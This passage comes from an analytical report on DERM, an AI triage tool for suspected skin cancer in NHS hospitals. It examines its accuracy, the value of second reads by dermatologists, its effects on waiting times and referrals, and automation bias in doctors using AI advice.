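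The gap is large, but the two groups were different patients, and their cleared lesions may not have had the same checks. A study that biopsies or follows up every cleared lesion will find more missed melanomas than a service that accepts a doctor's opinion. Edge Health compared groups with a similar share of melanomas, which removes one source of bias but doesn't correct for differences in checking. The result supports the view that DERM is not obviously worse than dermatologists at ruling out melanoma, but it doesn't establish that DERM is five times safer.

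Other evaluations provide less evidence on accuracy. Edge Health also studied the pathway at University Hospitals Leicester, and the white paper cites that work as evidence of faster lesion review. The University of Surrey and the consultancy Unity Insights evaluated DERM in 9,649 patients at four NHS sites between February 2022 and April 2023. NIHR ARC KSS, a publicly funded research partnership in Kent, Surrey and Sussex, concluded in an evaluation summary that DERM had performed accurately and safely in hospitals and community hubs, although the hubs needed a larger sample. The summary also notes limited data on the impact of missed cancers.

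### The Salford study

Salford Royal Hospital began using DERM in November 2024. Its own dermatologists, with colleagues in Manchester, analysed the first three months in *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*. DERM assessed 1,230 lesions in that time, and they took different routes:

| Route | Lesions |
|---|---|
| Straight to an in-person dermatologist, with DERM's diagnosis attached | 711 |
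| Remote review by a dermatologist because DERM could not use the image | 208 |
| Remote review by a dermatologist of a lesion that DERM had diagnosed | 311 |

At Salford, a dermatologist reviews every lesion that DERM marks for discharge. These appear to be the 311 lesions in the last row. The dermatologist discharged 231 and called patients in for the other 80.

In total, 274 lesions (22%) left the pathway before an in-person visit. Earnshaw and colleagues overstate the software's effect when they describe these as appointments saved by the AI. A dermatologist reviewed all 274, and 43 of them seem to have come from the group whose images DERM could not analyse. Dermatologists reading images without AI would also have discharged some of the remaining 231. In DERM-005, unaided dermatologists left about two-thirds of lesions off the urgent list.

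#### The seven cancers

Dermatologists biopsied 35 of the 80 lesions that the second reader had referred for in-person assessment. Four were cancers (one SCC and three BCCs). DERM had labelled all four benign, so those patients would have been discharged if it had been used autonomously.

The NPV was 98.7%, based on four cancers among 311 proposed discharges, which is lower than the company's 99.5%. With so few cancers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 96.7% to 99.6%, so the two figures may not conflict. The true NPV could also be lower than 98.7%, since the study did not follow up the 231 lesions that DERM and the second reader both classed as harmless.

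Three more cancers, an invasive melanoma and two BCCs, were among the 711 lesions sent straight to an in-person visit. DERM had labelled all three as actinic keratosis, a pre-cancerous patch that rarely needs urgent attention. Each patient saw a dermatologist, who ordered a biopsy.

Earnshaw and colleagues add the two groups together and warn that autonomous use might have missed seven cancers. That number depends on how a hospital handles lesions labelled actinic keratosis. In the usual NHS arrangement, a dermatologist reviews those images, so only the four patients with a benign result would have left without anyone reviewing theirs. A hospital that moved suspected actinic keratoses to its routine list could leave someone with an invasive melanoma waiting for months. The melanoma in Salford is a reason to keep those lesions in the urgent queue, even if DERM works autonomously on lesions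 it labels benign.

#### Why the specificity was only 21%

The study reports a sensitivity of 95.3% for DERM and a specificity of 21%. Both come from 353 lesions that had a biopsy and a DERM diagnosis. The published percentages imply the following numbers:

| | Cancer (148) | Not cancer (205) |
|---|---|---|
| DERM labelled it as cancer | 141 | 162 |
| DERM gave another label | 7 | 43 |
| Dermatologist's first diagnosis was cancer | 131 | 80 |
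| Dermatologist's first diagnosis was something else | 17 | 125 |

DERM's score for harmless lesions counted only those that had worried a dermatologist enough to order a biopsy. DERM correctly labelled 43 of those 205 lesions (21%) as something other than cancer. The score left out the 231 lesions that the second reader discharged, which were mostly the easy ones. Counting them as correctly cleared would raise it to 274 of 436, or 63%.

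The 63% figure still leaves out many lesions that went to an in-person visit but had no biopsy. Assuming that none of these was cancer, the specificity for all Salford lesions with a DERM diagnosis could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%, depending on how DERM had labelled them. The 65% to 73% from other studies includes harmless lesions that nobody biopsied, with a dermatologist's opinion as the reference standard. Most of the gap between those figures and Salford's 21% could therefore come from which lesions the researchers counted, rather than from DERM performing far worse there.

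The company's data show a similar contrast. McLauchlan and colleagues estimate that autonomous use could prevent nearly nine in ten assessments of lesions that clinicians had diagnosed as benign, but only about one in four unnecessary biopsies. DERM is good at clearing lesions that a dermatologist would also find easy, but much less useful for benign lesions that end up being biopsied.

#### Why the dermatologists appeared to miss more cancers

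In the Salford study, dermatologists had a sensitivity of 88.5%, significantly lower than DERM's 95.3%. The other 11.5% of cancers counted as missed because the first diagnosis on the form requesting surgery was not cancer, but the dermatologists had not overlooked them. DERM-003 also counted a cancer as missed if the doctor wrote down another diagnosis, even when the same doctor ordered the biopsy.

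All 148 cancers were in the analysis because a dermatologist had ordered a biopsy. The study can therefore show how often dermatologists diagnosed the cancer correctly, but not how often they sent a patient with cancer home without a biopsy.

Dermatologists gave the exact diagnosis more often than DERM did. Among 318 biopsied lesions that had gone straight to an in-person visit, the dermatologists were right for 62%, DERM for 29% and the referring GPs for 22%. DERM scored low partly by design, because it reports the most serious condition that crosses a threshold rather than the most likely one. The dermatologists had also examined the patient and could see DERM's label. Earnshaw and colleagues worry that so many wrong labels could influence doctors (automation bias), and suggest that DERM report only "malignant", "premalignant" or "benign".

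They conclude that removing human review may be premature. The four cancers support that, though they come from one hospital over three months, and none was a melanoma.

### What a second read adds

The hospitals' second readers disagreed with DERM often, and usually the lesion was not cancer.

| | Proposed discharges | Overturned by second reader | Cancers among those overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
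| Birmingham, version A | 1,393 | 502 (36%) | 11 |
| West Suffolk, version A | 168 | 81 (48%) | 1 |
| Birmingham, version B | 1,486 | 588 (40%) | 0 |
| West Suffolk, version B | 297 | 146 (49%) | 0 |
| Salford | 311 | 80 (26%) | 4 |

(Thomas and colleagues counted patients and the Salford researchers counted lesions, so the rows are only roughly comparable.)

In Birmingham and West Suffolk, second readers kept 1,317 patients on the pathway, and 12 of them (one in 110) had cancer. In Salford, the figure was one in 20. Hospital dermatologists reviewed the 1,317 cases and discharged 476 straight away, which suggests that the second readers were more cautious than the doctors who would otherwise have made the decision.

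Thomas and colleagues concluded that their results were good enough to drop the second read. They noted that only 1.2% of the overturned cases from version A were cancers, and none from version B. The 1.2% is West Suffolk's rate alone, and the rate for both hospitals together was 12 of 583, or 2.1%.

Second readers found no cancers among version B's 1,783 proposed discharges. This is stronger evidence, but Salford's results make it hard to rely on. At the rate of wrongly cleared cancers seen in Salford, second readers would have found about 23. Chance cannot explain a difference that large. The software may have changed between 2022 and 2024, and the patients and second readers certainly differed. Some patients in Birmingham and West Suffolk were also still waiting for a final diagnosis when Thomas and colleagues analysed the data. A hospital cannot assume that a low miss rate elsewhere will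 hold for its own patients.

#### The gain and the cost

The second read in Salford caught 4 more of the 148 known cancers, raising sensitivity by nearly three percentage points. If a second read raised sensitivity from 95% to 98% in a larger service, with 600 cancers among 10,000 lesions, the number missed would fall from 30 to 12, and 18 more patients would be diagnosed without delay.

DERM would clear about 6,200 of those lesions. If second readers overturned 26% to 41% of those decisions, as they did in Salford and with version B, about 1,600 to 2,500 lesions would stay on the pathway, or roughly 90 to 140 for each extra cancer found. Most would need only another look at the images, but some patients would have an appointment or a biopsy for a harmless lesion.

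Whether the extra reviews are worthwhile depends on which cancers the second reader finds. Three of the four cancers the second reader found in Salford were basal cell carcinomas, for which a few months' delay would often do little harm. Many hospitals would accept 140 extra reviews to find one early melanoma.

A second read of 6,200 lesions would also take about 1,030 hours, at the ten minutes a lesion assumed in Marsden and colleagues' costings. Reviewing the flagged lesions would take about another 640 hours. The total, about 1,670 hours, is the same time dermatologists would need to read all 10,000 images without AI. The hospital would then have to look again at every case the second reader overturned.

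A second read can still help a hospital if Skin Analytics supplies the dermatologist, because someone outside the hospital then does the work for a fee. The read may also take less than ten minutes when DERM has already separated out the likely harmless lesions. But it saves the health service little specialist time overall, which is why the company and NHS England are interested in autonomous use.

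#### How many patients autonomous use would discharge

Salford discharged 19% of the lesions DERM assessed, and would have discharged about 25% without the second read. In Birmingham and West Suffolk, DERM classed 15% to 31% of patients as eligible for discharge, depending on the hospital and the software version. The company's forecast for the South East is slightly above this range, at up to a third of urgent referrals. Stanciuc notes that the figure is up to 40% elsewhere in the same announcement.

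In the German medical journal Deutsches Ärzteblatt, *Autonomer KI-Agent könnte Kapazitäten für Tausende dermatologischer Termine schaffen* (2 October 2026) described a system from a British research group that uses dermoscopic photographs to judge how urgently a referred patient needs further assessment. If a lesion looks harmless, the system can give the patient safety advice and send them home without any medical check. According to the headline, it could free capacity for thousands of dermatology appointments. That figure measures workload, and a service could free that many appointments while missing more cancers than before.

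Early discharges do not necessarily reduce waiting times. *Real-world effectiveness of AI-assisted lesion triage on cancer waiting times*, by Carson, Fleming and colleagues, found no consistent improvement across 24 NHS trusts.

### Patients who went home

None of these records shows what later happened to most of the discharged patients. The search for returning patients in Birmingham and West Suffolk covered only the same pathway, so it would have missed anyone who saw a private dermatologist or joined the routine list. Thomas and colleagues raise this problem and recommend that companies and hospitals search actively for repeat visits.

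NHS England's *Exploring the future* describes another safeguard, a message sent some months after discharge that prompts patients to check the lesion and tells them how to come back. This could help someone whose melanoma has visibly changed. It would be less reliable for a slow-growing BCC. A patient who does not respond may be well or may not have checked.

A more complete method is to link the discharge records to the national cancer registry, which collects diagnoses from across England. After a year or two, researchers would look up everyone DERM had cleared and count those with a skin cancer at the same site. Among 10,000 discharged patients with one lesion each, they would expect about 50 cancers if the company's NPV of 99.5% is right, or about 130 if Salford's 98.7% is closer. Researchers could distinguish between these rates without anyone biopsying harmless moles.

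Some of the cancers would have developed after the photograph. Thomas and colleagues describe having three dermatologists and an AI expert review the original images to judge whether each cancer was probably already there. Researchers could also look up patients whom dermatologists had discharged after viewing their images, which would give the fair comparison that Edge Health's analysis lacks.

Independent monitoring is also missing. Under the scheme Thomas and colleagues propose, hospitals supply the pathology results, and the manufacturer investigates each false negative and publishes the performance reports. They acknowledge that the public can see little of how manufacturers do this work. Their dataset is not openly available, and researchers have to ask the company's staff for it. Skin Analytics says that outside auditors have checked much of the data it publishes. Auditors can confirm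 that the company counted the known outcomes correctly, but they can't fill in outcomes that nobody collected.

Birmingham and West Suffolk had no reliable pre-DERM figures for biopsies, discharges or cancers other than melanoma, so Thomas and colleagues could not say whether the software had changed any of them.

Follow-up matters more once a hospital moves to autonomous use, because second readers found the 12 wrongly cleared cancers in Birmingham and West Suffolk and the four in Salford. A hospital that stops second reads without replacing them will record fewer missed cancers, even if the software misses as many as before. It could keep part of the check by asking a dermatologist to review a random sample of discharges. If one discharge in 200 were a cancer, a sample of 500 would contain two or three, which is enough to reveal a serious failure but too few to detect a small decline in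 accuracy.

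## Whether AI triage shortens waits and what it does to the rest of the service

When a hospital discharges a patient on DERM's result, one fewer person may need a dermatologist. This does not automatically give dermatologists more time or other patients quicker answers, though announcements about AI triage often imply that it does.

Suppose DERM clears 25 of every 100 referred patients. The hospital saves 12.5 hours if a dermatologist would have seen all 25 in half-hour appointments, but only about four if the dermatologist would have discharged them from photographs at ten minutes each. Other patients hear sooner only if a shortage of dermatologists was delaying them and the hospital spends the saved hours on them. Extra dermatologist time does little for someone waiting for a photography slot or a pathology report.

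### Waiting times at 24 trusts

NHS England expects that discharging around 30% of patients through DERM will free capacity and give others faster diagnoses. Carson, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world effectiveness of artificial-intelligence-assisted lesion triage on cancer waiting times*, tested whether waits fell. They used public data from 24 NHS trusts on the share of patients who waited more than 28 days for an answer, in breach of the Faster Diagnosis Standard.

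Their method, an interrupted time series, compares what happened after a change with what the earlier trend would have led to. In its simplest form, researchers fit this equation to each trust's monthly figures:

breach rate = *a* + *b* × month + *c* × (1 once AI is in use, otherwise 0) + *d* × months since AI began

Here *a* is the starting level, *b* is the trend before AI, *c* is the immediate change when AI starts, and *d* is the change in the trend afterwards. If AI shortens waits, *c* or *d* should be negative.

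An imaginary trust's breach rate falls by half a percentage point a month, from 30% one January to 24% the next, when the trust switches AI on. A year later the rate is 17%. It would have been 18% if the old trend had continued, so the interrupted time series attributes one point of the fall to AI. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute the whole seven-point fall to AI.

Carson and colleagues combined the trusts' results and found no consistent improvement. After trusts introduced AI, breaches fell at some and rose at others. The average is therefore a poor guide to what any one hospital should expect, and the researchers recommend that hospitals evaluate the effect locally before the NHS adopts the technology widely.

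A large, general benefit from AI triage would probably have been visible. In 2023/24, about 18% of urgent skin patients (120,000 of 650,000) waited longer than 28 days. If AI gave a quarter of all patients a prompt answer, and those patients would otherwise have waited past 28 days as often as everyone else, the rate would drop to about 14% even if nobody else's wait changed. The rate has not fallen consistently, which suggests that trusts discharged fewer than a quarter of patients this way, that most of those patients would have had an answer within 28 days anyway, or that delays elsewhere cancelled out the gain.

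The design cannot separate the effect of AI from that of other changes in the same month, such as a consultant leaving or a new photography clinic opening. The public figures also cover all urgent skin referrals at a trust, including patients whose lesions DERM cannot assess. And a breach rate is a crude measure of waiting, because a patient whose wait falls from 60 days to 35 still counts as a breach, so some trusts may have shortened waits without reducing breaches.

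Rubeta Matin, the paper's corresponding author, chairs the AI working party of the British Association of Dermatologists, which represents the doctors whose work DERM partly replaces. But anyone can check the analysis against the published waiting times, which is not true of most data on DERM.

### Delays later in the pathway

AI triage can speed up one step of a pathway without speeding up diagnosis, as a randomised trial with chest X-rays found. In LungIMPACT, which Woznitza, Smith and colleagues describe in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, software moved abnormal X-rays to the front of the radiologists' queue. The trial covered 93,326 X-rays at five NHS trusts. The median time to a radiologist's report fell from 47 hours to 34, according to NIHR UCLH BRC's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays does not speed up lung cancer*. But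 among the 558 patients with lung cancer, the median time to diagnosis was 44 days with AI and 46 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Woznitza blamed the lack of improvement on the steps after the report, such as booking a CT scan and finding a clinic slot.

The parallel with skin cancer is imperfect because the X-ray software only reordered the queue, whereas DERM can free capacity by taking people out of it. However, a patient with a flagged lesion may still have to wait for surgery and pathology, which DERM does not speed up.

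Even without AI, teledermatology has shortened the wait for a first appointment but left long waits for later steps. In the studies that Mederle and colleagues reviewed, patients reached their first clinic about ten days sooner than with conventional referral, but in several programmes lesion removal or the pathology result still took around 45 to 67 days. In one New Zealand service, a dermatologist gave advice within about a day, but action followed only after about 65 days. *Community-Based Teledermatology for Urgent Suspected Skin Cancer*, a computer simulation of an English-style urgent pathway, predicted a clinical diagnosis about ten days sooner, with pathology as the next major constraint.

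Because the 28-day clock can stop before the pathology result, a hospital could reduce its breaches without shortening this part of the wait.

It is also uncertain whether quicker triage finds melanomas at an earlier stage. Mederle and colleagues describe a Spanish teledermatology network where melanomas averaged 1.06 mm thick, compared with 1.64 mm after conventional referral. In a US study, melanomas referred through teledermatology were thicker than those first seen in person. Differences between the patients using each route may explain the results in both countries.

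Bradford's hospitals are also trying to shorten the later steps. According to Digital Health's *Bradford Teaching Hospitals uses AI to detect skin cancer faster* (2026), the photography clinic runs next door to a dermatology clinic at the same time. If DERM flags a lesion, the patient goes straight to the dermatologist, who can remove it immediately. This could eliminate the wait between triage and surgery, but so far a shorter wait is only an aim. The sample still has to go to a laboratory.

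### Measured and modelled gains

Most of the favourable figures do not measure the time to an answer, and the largest come from models. *Multi-centre prospective clinical performance analysis*, by Brewer, Salehi and colleagues, reported on DERM at 11 NHS sites between April 2022 and November 2023. NIHR ARC KSS's *Evaluation of Deep Ensemble for the Recognition of Malignancy (DERM)* summarises work by Unity Insights and the University of Surrey at four sites. Stanciuc reported Skin Analytics' own forecast for the South East rollout.

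| Reported gain | Source | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| First appointment 11 days sooner | Brewer and colleagues | Reported by one site |
| 10% fewer biopsies and 13% fewer routine follow-ups | Brewer and colleagues | Reported by the same site |
| 2,600 dermatologist appointments saved a year at an average trust | NIHR ARC KSS | Modelled |
| 42% less time spent reviewing images than with ordinary teledermatology | NIHR ARC KSS | Modelled |
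| 13,500 consultant hours, or about 27,000 appointments, freed a year in the South East | Stanciuc | Modelled by the company |

The 11-day improvement is the only figure in the table about waiting. It comes from one of the 11 sites, and sites where waits stayed the same had less reason to report a change. It also doesn't show what waits would have been if the earlier trend had continued. Everyone who wrote the paper worked for Skin Analytics, as an employee or contractor. In a UK study that Mederle and colleagues reviewed, sorting patients by photograph, without AI, produced a similar gain, cutting the median wait for a clinic from 24 days to 14. If Brewer and colleagues' site introduced photographs and DERM together, the photographs alone could account for the improvement.

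The estimate of 2,600 appointments saved has a similar problem. The model was based on a trust with 4,320 suspected skin cancer referrals a year, so the saving equals 60% of referrals. In the live services at Birmingham, West Suffolk and Salford, DERM cleared a much smaller share. The model compared DERM with a pathway in which patients saw a dermatologist in person, so the saving probably includes many patients whom a dermatologist kept out of clinic after looking at their photographs. Hospitals can do this without AI. Staff told the evaluators that the new services had transformed capacity, but the evaluators could not tell whether DERM or teledermatology was responsible.

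The 42% reduction in reviewing time is the more useful estimate for a hospital that already reads images remotely. It is also uncertain because the evaluators could not get detailed data on how each site had performed before DERM. They also warn that their figures for ordinary teledermatology came disproportionately from the best services. This would make DERM's advantage look smaller than it would be at a typical hospital.

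The South East forecast equals half an hour of consultant time for each appointment saved. That is plausible if the patient would otherwise have attended a clinic. If a dermatologist would have taken ten minutes to discharge each of the same 27,000 patients from photographs, the saving would be 4,500 hours, a third of the forecast. Across 18 trusts, the saving would fall from about 14 hours a week at each trust to about 5.

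Edge Health's 2024 white paper for NHS England suggests only that AI could reduce waits, and it describes its savings estimates as "illustrative". Some of the announcements that followed were less cautious.

### What the hospital did before

The gain from AI depends on how many patients a hospital could already discharge without it. *Evidence-Based Evolution*, a presentation by Dovey, Skin Analytics' commercial director, reports "capacity gains" at Chelsea and Westminster of 31% with teledermatology alone, 48% with AI and a second read, and 58% with autonomous AI.

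Dovey does not define these percentages. They may be the share of patients who leave the urgent pathway early, though in DERM-005 dermatologists at the same hospital kept 72% of non-cancers off the urgent list. Taken at face value, the figures mean that AI adds 17 percentage points over teledermatology alone if a second reader checks its discharges, and 27 if nobody checks them. A hospital that switched directly from face-to-face clinics to autonomous AI could attribute the full 58% to AI, although teledermatology alone could have achieved more than half of it.

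Dovey's figures for West Suffolk show how much of the work dermatologists still do:

| | Discharged through DERM | Avoided a face-to-face appointment |
|---|---|---|
| With a second read | 11% | 65% |
| Autonomous use | 22% | 73% |

Dropping the second read doubled the discharge rate but raised the share of patients who avoided a clinic visit by only eight percentage points. If that share includes everyone DERM discharged, about half of all patients avoided a visit for some other reason, most likely because a dermatologist had reviewed their images. A press release could therefore truthfully report that 73% of patients in an AI pathway did not need to come in, even though DERM had discharged fewer than a third of those patients.

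The second read also creates work. Across the four sites in the NIHR ARC KSS evaluation, second readers overturned 754 of DERM's proposed discharges, or 36%. Hospital dermatologists then discharged 307 of those patients. Seven of the 754 had cancer, mostly low-risk BCC. For the other 747, overturning the decision led to at least one more review of the images.

A poor teledermatology service has more to gain from AI than a good one, but it might gain as much from better cameras and training. Dovey blames West Suffolk's earlier difficulties with teledermatology partly on poor images and low uptake. DERM comes with trained photographers and standard equipment, which would also help a dermatologist. To isolate the effect of the software, researchers would have to photograph two groups of patients in the same way and use DERM for only one.

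### Patients who leave the urgent queue

The strongest argument for removing harmless lesions from the urgent queue is that the queue delays care for other patients. Urgent skin referrals rose from 159,430 in 2009/10 to 506,456 in 2019/20. Over the same period, the share of routine dermatology patients seen within 18 weeks fell from over 94% to 80%. Thomas and colleagues report that hospitals have often cancelled routine clinics since the pandemic to fit in urgent patients. Doctors find about a quarter of melanomas at routine or follow-up appointments, so some of the patients whose appointments are cancelled have cancer.

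Patients discharged from the urgent pathway may also face a second wait, for routine care. DERM may rule out cancer without identifying the cause of a lesion's itching or bleeding, and the GP may then make a routine referral. The 28-day clock stops once the patient hears that they do not have cancer, so the published breach figures would not include the months on the routine list. If one in five of 2,500 discharged patients took this path, a proportion invented for illustration, the routine queue would gain 500 people. Carson and colleagues measured only the urgent standard, so a hospital would have to track its own discharged patients to find the real proportion.

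The danger is greater if the patient has cancer. In LungIMPACT, when both the AI and the radiologist judged a cancer patient's X-ray normal, the median time to diagnosis was 177 days, compared with 38 days when both judged it abnormal. Some of those tumours may not have been visible on the X-ray, so false reassurance may not explain the whole gap. A missed melanoma could face a similar delay because nobody would still be looking for it.

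Moving lesions labelled as actinic keratosis to the routine list carries a related risk, because the label can be wrong. DERM gave that label to the invasive melanoma in Salford, but the patient saw a dermatologist, and the harm from a long wait remains hypothetical. The usual review by a dermatologist protects such patients only if it happens before anyone lowers their priority.

Patients discharged from photographs also lose the chance of a full skin examination. A person referred for a harmless wart on the chest may have a melanoma on the back that neither they nor the GP has noticed. A dermatologist seeing them in person might find it, but DERM analyses only the lesion in the photograph, as does a dermatologist working from the same image. This is therefore a drawback of teledermatology in general, and AI adds to it only for patients who would otherwise have attended a clinic. Neither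 the NIHR ARC KSS summary nor Carson and colleagues' data on waiting times shows how often such a cancer goes unnoticed.

Some discharged patients may go back to their GP because they are still worried or don't trust the result, but the evidence for this is indirect and comes from people using a phone app.

### More biopsies

In 2019 a Dutch health insurer offered 2.2 million adults free use of SkinVision, an app that rates photographs of skin lesions as low or high risk. *An artificial intelligence based app for skin cancer detection* (Smak Gregoor, Sangers and colleagues, 2023) compared a year of insurance claims for 18,960 people who used the app with claims for 56,880 similar people who did not.

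| | App users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Had a claim for a cancer or pre-cancer | 6.0% | 4.6% |
| Had a claim for a mole or other benign growth | 5.9% | 1.7% |
| Biopsies or excisions by GPs, per 1,000 people | 75 | 34 |
| Hospital excisions of benign lesions, per 1,000 people | 20 | 5 |

For every 1,000 users, about 14 more people had a claim for a cancer or pre-cancer, and about 42 more had one for something benign. The app was associated with three extra people treated or assessed for a harmless lesion for each extra person with a cancer or pre-cancer. The claims did not record the type or stage of cancer, and some of the extra findings were actinic keratoses that might never have caused trouble.

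People who download a skin cancer app are probably more worried about their skin than those who don't. Matching on age, sex and medical history cannot remove that difference, so some of the extra visits might have happened without the app. But the two groups had similar numbers of claims for unrelated skin conditions, so the users were not simply people who saw doctors about their skin more often.

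Users still went to doctors after the app reassured them. Among those who received only low-risk results, 3.5% had a claim for a mole or benign growth, compared with 1.7% of their matched non-users, but they had no clear excess of cancers or pre-cancers. This is indirect evidence that some patients cleared by DERM might also keep seeking help, though a GP would already have examined the lesion in most of those cases.

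The Dutch results do not show that hospital triage increases biopsies. People use SkinVision before a doctor has seen the lesion, so its false alarms create new patients. DERM is usually used on people a GP has already referred, and a false alarm keeps them in the queue they had joined. Biopsies fell by 10% at the one site with biopsy figures in Brewer and colleagues' report. The Dutch study is a better guide to what might happen if products such as DERM Zero became common in pharmacies.

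### More referrals once waits fall

If AI shortens the queue, GPs may refer more patients. A GP who is fairly sure a mole is harmless might watch it for a month when the hospital is slow, but refer the patient at once if an answer takes only a few days.

*How do family doctors respond to reduced waiting times for cancer diagnosis* (Hayes, Meacock and colleagues, 2023) found evidence of this with other cancers. Five hospital trusts in England piloted the 28-day standard in 2017, before it applied nationally. Hayes and colleagues compared changes at these trusts with changes elsewhere over the same years. They used breaches of the older two-week target for a first specialist appointment because the NHS did not yet publish 28-day figures.

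At the three trusts that piloted the standard for bowel cancer, breaches fell from 4.8% of patients to 2.7%, while at other trusts they rose from 6.0% to 7.5%. After adjustment for differences between the trusts, the pilot was associated with a fall of 3.9 percentage points. GP practices that had sent all their suspected cancer patients to these trusts increased their bowel referrals by 10.8% relative to practices that had sent none. The researchers estimate that GPs would refer another 35,731 patients a year for suspected bowel cancer if every trust in England cut its breaches by as much.

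In the lung cancer pilots, by contrast, waits at the two trusts did not improve and if anything got worse, while referrals from the practices that used them fell by 10.5%. This fits the idea that GPs refer less when waits are long, but Hayes and colleagues advise caution because the change in lung waits was not statistically clear. The bowel result is also uncertain, because the increase in referrals was not significant when the analysis covered only the first year. The NHS had also publicised the pilots to GPs, which might itself have prompted some referrals.

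If skin referrals grew as much as the bowel referrals did, a hospital with 10,000 referrals a year would receive 11,080, though the actual growth could be larger or smaller. If AI discharged a quarter of them, 8,310 patients would remain for the dermatologists. Without the growth, 7,500 would remain, so the growth would cancel about a third of the reduction. AI would not reduce the photography clinic's work, and the clinic would have 1,080 more people to photograph.

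The extra patients would mostly be people whom GPs considered unlikely to have cancer, so a smaller share of DERM's flags would be correct. But about a third of melanomas and SCCs in England are diagnosed outside the urgent pathway. If GPs expected a quick answer and so referred some of those patients urgently instead of routinely, the queue would grow and some cancers would be found months earlier.

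## How doctors and patients respond to the AI's answer

DERM's result affects a patient only when someone acts on it. A dermatologist may accept a wrong label or overrule a correct one. A patient who hears that a mole is benign may stop worrying, go back to the GP anyway or ignore later changes to the mole. Two hospitals using the same software on similar patients could therefore miss different numbers of cancers.

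### Doctors' accuracy with AI help

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when it conflicts with one's own judgement or other evidence. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning. Doctors can also make the opposite mistake of dismissing a correct suggestion.

In experiments, AI help usually makes doctors better at diagnosing skin lesions, and those with the least training gain most. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* cites a 2024 analysis of 12 studies and 67,700 diagnoses in which AI help improved sensitivity and specificity, especially among doctors who were not dermatologists.

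There is much less evidence from clinics. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?*, a 2026 review of earlier reviews, reports mixed evidence on real-world outcomes, such as fewer biopsies. Of the 11 prospective melanoma studies that Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues reviewed, only one measured how dermatologists performed with AI help. In *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* (2026), Ivanovic, Popa and colleagues found only three randomised trials in more than two decades of research. In one, non-experts' diagnostic accuracy was 53.9% with AI and 43.8% without.

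Developers often suggest that doctors would use AI better if it explained its diagnoses. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 76 dermatologists. Each diagnosed 16 dermoscopic images, half melanomas and half moles, with the AI's diagnosis beside each one. They then diagnosed the same images again, this time with the visual features that supported the AI's diagnosis also shown. Their balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The benefit was unrelated to experience. Some of the gain may have come from seeing the images twice. Nobody diagnosed the images without AI, so the experiment can't show how much the AI helped overall.

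The dermatologists disagreed with the plain AI in 109 of 753 recorded cases (14%). The AI had a balanced accuracy of 86.5% on the larger set from which the researchers drew the study images. If it did equally well on the study images, the dermatologists accepted about 70% of its wrong answers and rejected about 12% of its right ones. This estimate is imprecise because the study used only 48 images and the count of disagreements leaves out some participants. Some dermatologists would also have made the same mistakes without the AI.

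### When the AI is wrong

Experiments in radiology have measured the effect of wrong advice more directly. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

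| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists were misled less, but even the very experienced ones were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. These figures probably overstate the danger in a clinic, because the researchers first built up the radiologists' trust and then made 30% of the suggestions wrong. A wrong rating on the scale also does not always mean a missed cancer.

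*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, compared people's answers before and after they saw the AI's. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. Students gained 13.0 points when it was right and lost 9.6 when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy improved by 4.4 points, but on images that showed disease it fell by 3.4. The same could happen in skin cancer triage. Harmless lesions far outnumber cancers, so overall accuracy could rise even as more cancers are missed.

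The danger is greater when the AI's errors follow a pattern. *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* cites a randomised study, not specific to skin, in which clinicians' accuracy fell by 11.3% when they saw predictions from a systematically biased model.

Many dermatologists are wary of AI. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, an Australian survey, 24.6% were willing to trust AI to diagnose skin cancer and 39.4% were not. Such doubts may protect patients from automation bias, but they could also lead doctors to dismiss correct warnings. The survey measured attitudes, but it doesn't show what dermatologists do with a particular lesion, and the radiologists in the mammogram experiment followed many wrong suggestions.

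### How independent a second read is

Second readers in the NHS overturned between 26% and 49% of DERM's proposed discharges, so they do not simply approve its decisions. But most of those lesions were harmless, so the overturn rate is weak evidence of how often readers notice the few cancers.

Every lesion in a second reader's queue is labelled "benign", and the label is nearly always right. Suppose DERM wrongly clears 23 cancers, as in the earlier example. A dermatologist who recognised 80% of them without seeing DERM's result would catch about 18. If seeing the label lowered that rate to 60%, the dermatologist would catch about 14.

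Dermatologists may also miss the same cancers as the software without being influenced by it. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained 25 neural networks on dermoscopic images and picked out images that all of them misclassified. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, then assessed 190 of these images and 80 that every network had classified correctly. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the dermatologists' agreement with the true diagnosis was 0.61 for the images the networks had classified correctly and 0.08 for those they had misclassified.

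Poor image quality explains part of this overlap. The dermatologists had trouble diagnosing 18 of the 270 images because they were blurred or otherwise poor. DERM rejects images that are too blurred, so the overlap may be smaller in the NHS. The networks were also not DERM, and in some of their errors they mistook one harmless growth for another. Still, a hospital can't assume that a dermatologist who recognises 90% of cancers in general will recognise 90% of those DERM has missed.

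Changing the order of the work could reduce the influence of the label. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) argues for collecting the human's and the AI's judgements separately and then combining them, instead of showing the AI's advice to the human. Its evidence includes data from 37 dermatologists who judged whether lesions were malignant, saw advice from a model that was right 83% of the time, and could then revise their answers.

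A dermatologist doing a second read would have to record a decision before seeing DERM's label. This would not help if the dermatologist already knew that DERM had cleared every lesion in the queue. A hospital could mix in some flagged lesions without identifying them, but reading those would take extra time.

### Exact diagnosis or broad category

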